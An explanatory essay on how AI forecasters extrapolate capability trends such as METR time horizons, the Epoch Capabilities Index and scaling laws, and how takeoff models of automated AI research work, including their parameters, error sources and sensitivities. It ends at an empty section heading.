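# Simple trend extrapolations and takeoff models in AI forecasting: how they work and how they are compared

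## What is being forecast, and the two kinds of model

AI forecasters try to predict when AI systems will reach given levels of ability and how quickly they will move beyond them. They mainly use two kinds of model. Trend extrapolations fit a curve to past measurements of AI capability and extend it. Takeoff models simulate future progress using equations for what drives it (researchers, computing power, and AI's own contribution to AI research). Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability.

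Both kinds of forecast draw on much the same data, which are consistent with very different dates. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It has 33 parameters, and one of its outputs is a date for the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. One parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling in the length of task an AI can complete is than the doubling before. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points out in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this parameter alone can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The size of the shift depends on the other settings. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project found that, with his settings, making every doubling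 equally hard delayed the Automated Coder by only five years, to 2034. Still, the date can depend heavily on this parameter, and METR acknowledges elsewhere that there is little data about it.

### The quantities

Training loss is the error a language model makes when it predicts the next piece of text. It falls smoothly as models grow, so its trend is easy to extrapolate, but it is hard to translate into specific abilities. A forecaster can predict next year's loss quite well without knowing whether the model will be able to debug a program. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares loss to reaction time in people, which correlates with intelligence but is not proportional to it.

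Benchmark scores are closer to what people care about. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and the score is usually the percentage right, so it has a ceiling: a straight line through 60% and 80% reaches 100% and then 120%, which means nothing. The real ceiling may sit lower, because some benchmarks contain errors, and on four-option questions pure guessing already earns 25%. Most benchmarks hit their ceilings within years or even months, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note. They model a score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

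score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The slope α depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. If α is 1 and capability rises in steps of 1 from the point where it matches the difficulty, the score goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3 even though capability rises steadily, so anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that progress was slowing.

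Ho and colleagues run this formula in reverse, estimating every C and D at once from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between models are meaningful. The scale has no maximum, so a forecaster can extend the index as far as he likes, but it doesn't show what a model scoring 180 would be able to do. Lewis adds that the scale's spacing comes from the assumed S-curve, which must have the same shape for every benchmark, and that benchmark designers pick questions to separate the models of the day. Those choices may account for some of the index's steadiness.

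The time horizon is meant to express AI capability in units that anyone can understand. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs an AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon; a stricter version uses 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI can work alone, and AIs usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

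By definition, a time horizon has no maximum. In the formula given in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the success rate lies between 0 and 1, but the horizon can be any positive task length. In practice, a shortage of long tasks limits which horizons can be measured reliably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or longer, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

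Long horizons are also hard to interpret. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months need collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a person's job for three years unaided, or only with the usual feedback from a manager. METR says there is no right answer, since no task in the suite involves interacting with a human. Horizons also vary by type of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software.

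The same progress looks roughly linear on the index and exponential on the time horizon. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so adding a constant number of points to the index multiplies the horizon by a constant factor. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a larger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Whether AI is improving exponentially therefore depends on the scale, and a forecaster who says it is should name the scale.

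### Shapes of growth

Growth is exponential if each doubling takes the same time, and superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the last. S-shaped growth looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a limit. The table gives made-up time horizons, in hours, for an AI whose horizon starts at one hour and first doubles after about six months. In the superexponential row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (6 months, 5.4, 4.9, 4.4...). The S-shaped row has a limit of 100 hours.

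| Months from now | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Superexponential | 1 | 4.3 | 29 | 415 | about 40,000 | infinite |
| S-shaped | 1 | 3.9 | 14 | 39 | 72 | 91 |

The last entry in the middle row is correct because, if each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings add up to only 60 months. The AI Futures Project relies on this in arguing that an AI that beat humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI will one day exist, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

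After a year, the values in the three rows are 4, 4.3 and 3.9. METR estimates that the error on a single horizon is about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models, so no measurement at that stage could distinguish the three. Early data also cannot determine the height of the S-curve's limit. METR declines to fit such a curve partly because small differences in the early data produce very different limits.

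### Effective compute and uplift

Nearly every takeoff model uses effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company triples its computing power, and better algorithms let it train an equally good model with half as much computing power, its effective compute has grown sixfold. Kwa assumes that computing power currently grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 2,197-fold in three years. Computing power can be measured by counting chips, but software efficiency has to be inferred, and the estimates are imprecise. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their results for different families of models range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

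Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies either effective labour or research output, and the two factors can differ enormously. In Kwa's formula for labour, if AI does a fraction f of the tasks, fast enough that people never wait for it, people can concentrate on the rest and effective labour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating 25%, 50%, 90% and 99% of tasks therefore gives labour uplifts of 1.33, 2, 10 and 100 respectively. Kwa guesses that the labour uplift in AI research was between 1.33 and 2 in January 2026.

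Research output rises by much less than labour, because extra workers get in each other's way and still have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Kwa models this by raising labour to a power below 1. With a power of 0.25, which is within his range, a tenfold labour uplift multiplies research output by only 1.8 if computing power stays the same. So a claim that AI has made a company's researchers "ten times as productive" could describe a tenfold rise in research output or a much smaller one, depending on which uplift the speaker means.

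### From scaling law to takeoff model

The simplest forecast relates capability to inputs. This is a scaling law, though people in the debate often use the term for any fitted capability trend. Ho and colleagues use C = k log F + b, where F is the computing power spent on training and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimate k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained by a single recipe, and get about 0.17 on average. Ten times the computing power then adds about 0.39 units of capability on their raw scale, on which GPT-5 is about 0.55 above GPT-4.5. The law holds the recipe fixed and doesn't include time, so it predicts the result of a training run of a given size but not when anyone will pay for one.

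A calendar trend plots capability against time, without holding the recipe fixed. Ho and colleagues find that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year from all causes combined. To derive that slope from the scaling law, a forecaster also needs to know how fast training compute grows and how fast algorithms improve. On Ho and colleagues' central estimates, better algorithms account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 units. The remaining 0.25 comes from computing power, which with their k requires training compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend doesn't need to know either rate separately, but must assume that their combined effect stays constant.

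A simple trend may not continue if growth in computing power slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties the growth of the time horizon to the growth of computing power, then applies OpenAI's projection of its future computing power. In the resulting forecast, AI reaches a time horizon of one month at 80% reliability seven years later than on the simple trend. Forecasters can account for such slowdowns by projecting each input separately. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* does this for algorithms, investment and hardware, and finds the date when they together meet an estimated requirement for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Growth in the inputs can speed up or slow down in such a model, but AI's capabilities do not affect it.

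A takeoff model drops that last assumption. More capable AI automates more research tasks, which raises effective labour. More labour produces more research, which improves software efficiency. Better software, multiplied by the available computing power, yields more capable AI. Each link in this loop needs a numerical estimate, such as how much of the work AI can do at a given level of effective compute, how much extra labour helps when experiments have to wait for chips, and how fast new ideas get harder to find. Kwa's simplified model has 8 parameters, compared with the AI Futures Model's 33, and Kwa says he based his values on educated guesses.

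Some of these numbers are very uncertain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* considers a case in which AI takes over AI research and improves its own software. One of its parameters, r, measures the returns to software research. Progress keeps accelerating after the initial boost if r is above 1 and slows down again if r is below 1. The estimate for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both outcomes, and Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 60%.

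Even with their extra structure, takeoff models still depend on the trend. The AI Futures Project starts by extending METR's time horizon trend and guessing which horizon an Automated Coder would need. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in inputs, AI's help with research, and horizon doublings that get easier. An error in the original trend therefore carries over into the adjusted forecast.

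### Timelines and takeoff speed

Forecasters use "timelines" for when a milestone arrives and "takeoff speed" for how fast progress runs afterwards. A simple trend can forecast timelines if someone supplies a threshold, and the choice of threshold matters a good deal. Kokotajlo wonders whether an Automated Coder needs an 80% time horizon of only one month or as much as 100 years. Those thresholds are about ten doublings apart, which is six years at METR's original seven-month doubling time and nearly three and a half at the four-month doubling time he sees in more recent models. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that he had cut his median estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about half a year.

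Trend extrapolation is of little use for the second question. A forecaster can extend the trend line past the Automated Coder, but doing so assumes that replacing a leading company's whole coding staff with AI leaves the pace of progress unchanged. That could be true if computing power is the bottleneck, but the past data cannot support it, because they contain no period in which AI did all the coding.

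Despite their name, not all takeoff models address the second question either. Kwa uses his only for timelines, because it doesn't separately represent research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. His median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and he warns that progress after that could be faster than his equations imply. Forethought's model covers only the period after AI has taken over the research. The AI Futures Model covers both periods, and its users state a separate forecast for each. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of its developers, put his median for the Automated Coder at mid-2032. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, would follow within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

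An early Automated Coder need not mean a fast takeoff. The two tend to go together in the AI Futures Model's simulations, since some of the same parameters speed up both. Kokotajlo, who trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines, is not sure that this is right. He argues that if the milestone comes late, companies will by then have accumulated vast amounts of computing power, and the takeoff could be extremely fast.

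## How a simple extrapolation is made

The best-known trend in AI links training loss to the size of the training run. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to their losses:

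loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra error from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra error from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, doubling the parameters cuts A/N^a by only 21% and doubling the text cuts B/D^b by only 18%, while E stays the same.

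For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of text, the formula gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Most of the avoidable loss therefore came from too little text. A model a quarter of the size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about as much computing power and has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. Hoffmann and colleagues trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

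In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had used an earlier scaling law to recommend that a company with ten times the computing power make its model 5.5 times larger and its training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed the difference partly to Kaplan's group using the same training schedule for every run, and partly to the size of the earlier models. Many of those models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly as models grow. So even for loss, a curve that fits small models well can lead to poor choices about large ones.

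### From loss to abilities

The formula predicts loss but not what a model can do. Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 0.056 lower than Gopher's, and the difference in their scores on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, varied widely by subject. In college physics, Chinchilla scored 46.1% against Gopher's 34.3%. The two tied in machine learning, and Chinchilla scored lower in econometrics, at 38.6% against 43.0%. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each subject has few questions, but nobody could have derived the pattern from the loss.

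Part of the difficulty comes from how benchmarks are scored. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) recounts an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that accuracy obscures the link with loss because it depends only on the model's top choice. Suppose three successive models give the right answer probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%, while one wrong answer stays at 35%. The loss improves with each model, but the score remains zero. When a slightly better fourth model gets the question right, the ability seems to appear suddenly.

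In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the set-up could also change the result. On one test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may overcome these problems.

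Loss is a better guide to capability when the training data stay the same. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the relationship between a model's training loss and its loss on other tests depends mainly on its training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) likewise describes a close match between loss and capability across changes in scale and architecture, so long as the data are fixed. Loss is therefore more useful for planning a company's next training run than for forecasting several years ahead, because companies change their data between model generations.

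A forecaster can predict loss first and then convert it into a score, or fit the score to computing power directly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compared the two methods and found that the two-stage method often fit the existing data more closely but predicted the scores of larger models less accurately.

Neither approach works when all the small models score close to zero, since there is then no trend to fit. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get round this by adding hints that make the questions easier. They might show a model the first 30% of a worked solution, or the whole solution with most of the words hidden. They then fit a single S-shaped curve to accuracy as a function of both model size and amount of help, and use it to predict how a large model would score without help. In their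 main test, on school mathematics problems, the hints came from a stronger model, which was given the solution and influenced each word of the answer. They fitted the curve to models trained with at most 10^20 arithmetic operations and predicted the score of one trained with a thousand times more. The large model scored 25.9%. The curve fitted with hints predicted this to within 3 points, while a standard scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low.

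This is an advance, but it predicts performance on one benchmark for one family of models trained with the same recipe. It does not predict what the best AI will be able to do in 2028. To forecast that, most forecasters plot capability directly against time, without using loss.

### METR's two steps

METR's first step, measuring each AI's time horizon, needs a length for every task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable timing and relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI then attempts each task, usually eight times, and METR fits this curve to its passes and failures:

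success rate = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the same S-curve that Ho and colleagues use, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and the success rate is 50%. Each AI has its own h and β, fitted to make its observed results most likely. Each task in a large family of similar tasks gets less weight in the fit.

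The same two numbers also give the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, h (the 50% horizon) is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is roughly 70 minutes. That is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, a difference of more than three doublings. The two horizons aren't independent, because both come from the same fitted curve. METR warns that getting better at very long tasks can lower an AI's 80% horizon by making that curve shallower.

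In the second step, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the AI's release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the first step does not use release dates, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

The slope is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR used the arithmetic mean of its human times instead of the geometric mean, the averages would rise by about 25%. If that lengthened every task equally, all the horizons would grow by a quarter and the line would move up, but its slope would stay the same. A milestone would arrive about a third of a doubling time earlier. METR also thinks it matters little whether GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was half a second or three seconds, because horizons have since grown by a factor of thousands.

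An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so their lengths are estimated. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that if those estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### When AI could do a month's work

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when an AI will have a 50% time horizon of one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. A working month is 10,020 minutes, 31 times as long, so the horizon has to double just under five times. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives three doubling times, depending on which AIs the trend line covers.

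| Period the line covers | Doubling time | Time needed | Horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 442 days | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 651 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | about 196 days | 974 days | July 2028 |

All three dates come from the same measurements and the same kind of curve, but they differ by about a year and a half. Using a long period averages out the luck of individual releases, but it requires GPT-2 to still be informative about AI in 2027. A short period reflects current methods better, but it contains fewer AIs, so a forecaster could easily mistake a brief spurt for a lasting trend.

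The forecast also depends on the starting point. METR has said that extending its long-run trend in a straight line puts the one-month horizon in 2030, well after the last date in the table. The dates differ largely because Opus 4.5 was ahead of the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, which at seven months per doubling would have grown to only 2.4 hours by November. A forecaster who starts from Opus 4.5 rather than the old line assumes that AI will keep this lead.

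Starting from a single AI is risky because its estimate can be very uncertain. METR's original estimate for Opus 4.5, on the previous version of the task suite, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that interval are three and a half doublings apart, which would take ten months at the fastest of the three rates and nearly two years at the slowest.

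### Epoch's index and its forecast for 2028

Epoch AI's index allows a similar extrapolation from a much wider set of tests. It relies on different benchmarks having some models in common. If a 2023 model and a 2024 model were scored on one test, and the 2024 model and a 2025 model on another, the 2024 model's scores make it possible to compare the other two. Ho and colleagues exclude every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because it would provide too few of these links.

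The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, a test of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

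A single number per model doesn't capture how its ability varies between tasks. Claude models, for example, do better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall capability, and worse on one that requires understanding images. The difficulty of new benchmarks is also hard to estimate because hardly any model has done well on them yet. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overstates this difficulty.

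The forecast is a straight line that rises 0.55 units a year and puts the best models at around 4.4 by October 2028. To interpret that number, Ho and colleagues compared capabilities with METR's horizons and found that the horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability. They report a horizon of 17 weeks for late 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be weeks of 168 hours, because the formula gives about 1,900 hours at 4.4 units, which is 11 such weeks but 48 working weeks of 40 hours.

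The same formula can estimate when AI will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That horizon corresponds to a capability of 3.74, which is 1.09 above GPT-5. At 0.55 units a year, AI would reach it two years after GPT-5's release, in August 2027. This is within a month of the middle date in the table, but it only weakly corroborates that date, because the conversion comes from METR's own horizons and no AI in that comparison had a horizon beyond a few hours. The estimate again depends on the period used to measure the trend. Ho and colleagues find a slope of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after it.

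### What the line takes for granted

A calendar trend assumes a steady pace of progress, which has so far depended on fast-growing inputs. Training runs have used exponentially more computing power, and companies have hired quickly. OpenAI's staff, for example, has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Spending has had to rise to pay for both. The equation of the line includes none of these inputs, so a forecaster can extend it to 2035 without noticing that this assumes far larger budgets.

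*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, makes perhaps the smallest change that deals with this. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve as companies spend more computing power on experiments, with new ideas possibly getting harder to find. If computing power grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing at a fixed proportion of that rate. Both parts of effective compute then depend on the growth of computing power, and the result is simple:

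future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth here means the exponential growth rate. If the growth rate of computing power halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and his co-authors checked one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of different sizes built with the same algorithms. A straight line between the logarithms of compute and horizon, with one slope for both families, accounted for 91% of the variation. This rose to 95% after they used Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula to adjust for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. At the estimated slope, ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. However, the points level off somewhat at the top, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

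OpenAI projects that its computing power will stay close to the past trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly. That slowdown would delay the one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. Distant milestones are delayed most, because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after the slowdown. If the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would be longer, and even a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

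The effect of this adjustment depends on the doubling time. Whitfill and his co-authors start from METR's seven-month trend. With a doubling time of 89 or 131 days, AI reaches the one-month horizon in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins, so the adjustment changes almost nothing. Their derivation also assumes that horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. If growth sped up in 2024, that assumption is wrong, and something other than computing power may have caused the change.

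The model leaves out human researchers, but this omission is minor. The paper roughly estimates that if companies kept hiring at the same pace, halving the growth of computing power would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A more important restriction is that AI in this model cannot speed up research unless computing power also grows, which rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption.

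Extending the line also means assuming that the tasks will remain representative of real work. METR mostly builds tasks that AIs cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two, and it acknowledges that this could bias the selection. Automatic grading is another problem, because any task that a computer can grade can also be used for training, and AI companies train heavily on such tasks. Horizons could therefore rise faster than AI's usefulness in jobs whose results can't be graded automatically.

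### Errors in the measurements

The error bars on each horizon are wide mainly because there are few tasks. The fitted curve also introduces errors. Until March 2026, a penalty in METR's code made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%.

The S-curve implies that a capable AI almost never fails a very short task, but in practice AIs occasionally do. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 35%.

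A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from a few tasks that involve optimising AI research code, on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

Task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to include many whose lengths METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best AIs. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR thinks the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

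These corrections overlap, so their effects can't just be added together. Most of them lower the newest 50% horizons more than the older ones, which makes the trend less steep. A calculation with only two AIs gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling every 141 days and a one-month horizon in July 2027. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 40% lower, the doubling time becomes 157 days and the date moves to January 2028. This half-year error is substantial, but the choice of period can cause a larger one.

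Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption of METR's curve, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They estimated the relationship from the data instead and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks held back from the fit, their estimates did better than a refined version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used.

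They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted their own estimates of AI ability without converting them into human time, the points nearly matched METR's horizons after rescaling. The flat stretch is short enough that METR's straight-line assumption still gives a sensible ranking and spacing of the AIs, even where the times in hours and minutes are inaccurate.

The assumption cannot be checked beyond the longest tasks in METR's suite. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and no task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours. They see no reason to expect the relationship between human time and difficulty to keep its present slope on longer tasks. In the working-month example, the horizon must double two and a half times to go from 320 minutes to 30 hours, and another two and a half times to reach 167 hours, so half of the forecast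 doublings involve tasks longer than any on which METR has tested an AI.

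## The equations behind takeoff models

METR's trend line rises at the same rate whether AI companies double their research staff or dismiss them. A takeoff model has to calculate the rate of progress from the research that goes into it. Most do this with a version of an equation from growth economics, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to relate research to productivity. Applied to AI software, it is:

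S' = R × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency relative to its starting value. If S is 4, one chip does as much useful AI work as four chips did originally. S' is how fast S is rising, and R is the current research input. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate:

S'/S = R × S^(−β)

The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, they don't get harder, and constant research effort produces exponential growth for ever. If β is 0.5, by the time software is four times as efficient, the same effort produces half the original growth rate, and a company would have to double its research input to restore it. If β is 1, constant effort adds the same absolute amount each year, so S might go 1, 2, 3, 4 instead of 1, 2, 4, 8. A negative β means each discovery makes the next one easier.

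Research input in turn depends on labour L and computing power C:

R = L^α × C^ζ

The exponent α, usually below 1, sets how quickly the returns to extra researchers diminish. With α = 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double R. The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how quickly the returns to extra computing power diminish.

### Growth without feedback

Suppose that people do all the research, and that staff and computing power both grow at steady rates. Software then settles into steady exponential growth. For the growth rate to stay constant, R has to rise exactly as fast as S^β, which gives:

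growth of S = (α × growth of L + ζ × growth of C) ÷ β

As in Whitfill and his co-authors' formula, growth here means the exponential rate. Suppose that α = 0.2, ζ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, which are all within Kwa's ranges. If staff doubles and computing power grows 2.6-fold each year, software efficiency grows about fivefold a year, which is also the current rate Kwa assumes.

So a takeoff model without feedback behaves like a trend extrapolation as long as the inputs keep growing at the same rates, but differs once input growth slows. If staff grew by only 10% a year and computing power by 25%, software growth would eventually fall from fivefold to 1.4-fold a year. Nearly all of that fall would come from the slower growth in computing power, which has the larger exponent.

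### When feedback makes progress accelerate

Now suppose that AI takes over all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L is proportional to S. C doesn't change. R is therefore proportional to S^α, and the growth rate of software becomes proportional to

S^(α−β)

In takeoff theory, the growth rate of software is proportional to the central expression S^(α−β), where S is the level of software. Better software supplies more researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by S^α, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by S^β. Progress accelerates if α is greater than β and slows down if α is smaller, so a feedback loop alone does not guarantee acceleration.

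Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(α−β). With α = 0.6 and β = 0.5, this factor is 2^0.1, or about 1.072, so each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the one before, or about 7% less time. The doubling times therefore add up to a finite total, 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 times the first. If the first doubling takes six months, S becomes infinite after about seven and a half years. With α = 0.4, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, and S never becomes infinite.

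A 7% difference becomes large as it compounds. The table shows how many months each successive thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes if the first doubling takes six months.

| β = 0.5 and | First thousandfold | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.6 | 45 | 22 | 11 |
| α = 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| α = 0.4 | 84 | 167 | 334 |

The first two doublings of the cases in the top and bottom rows would be hard to tell apart, but by the third thousandfold improvement the cases differ by a factor of 30.

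Davidson and Houlden's parameter r, the returns to software research, is α divided by β in this notation. It is 1.2 in the top row and 0.8 in the bottom row. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Cumulative input counts all the research so far, so 200 people working for one year count as much as 100 people working for two.

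Their historical example of r above 1 is the human population. More people could grow more food, and they also invented better ways of farming, so output more than doubled when the population doubled. The population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between α and β. Two forecasters could therefore agree on r and still expect very different takeoffs. If α were 0.06 and β were 0.05, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take only 0.7% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would together take about 145 times as long as the first.

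So far, doubling S has only doubled the number of AI researchers. If better software also makes each of them more capable, effective labour rises faster than S. If it rises as S^1.3, for example, progress accelerates when 1.3 × α exceeds β. The values α = 0.4 and β = 0.5 now meet this condition, since 1.3 × 0.4 is 0.52. Davidson and colleagues argue that allowing for better capabilities raises r significantly, because data on efficiency alone leave out what new models can do that old ones couldn't.

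### Limits to software

Software can't become infinitely efficient, so any acceleration has to end. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model linking AI progress to the world economy, handles this by multiplying the growth rate by

(log S_max − log S) ÷ (log S_max − log S_0)

where S_0 is the starting efficiency and S_max is the ceiling. The factor starts at 1 and falls to 0 as software approaches the ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times the starting efficiency, the factor is one half when software has improved a thousandfold.

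Adding this factor to the accelerating example above, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.5, nearly eliminates the acceleration. Growth peaks only 6% above its initial rate, when software is about 45 times as efficient as at the start. By the time software has improved a thousandfold, growth is back to its initial rate, because the ceiling cancels the doubling that feedback would have produced. With this ceiling, growth speeds up only if α exceeds β by more than 0.07.

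That result depends on the ceiling slowing progress from the start. If software improved unhindered until it was close to the ceiling, progress would accelerate for a long time first. Davidson and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, which would make any acceleration the early part of an S-curve, but that leaves open how much software would improve before progress slows.

### Partial automation

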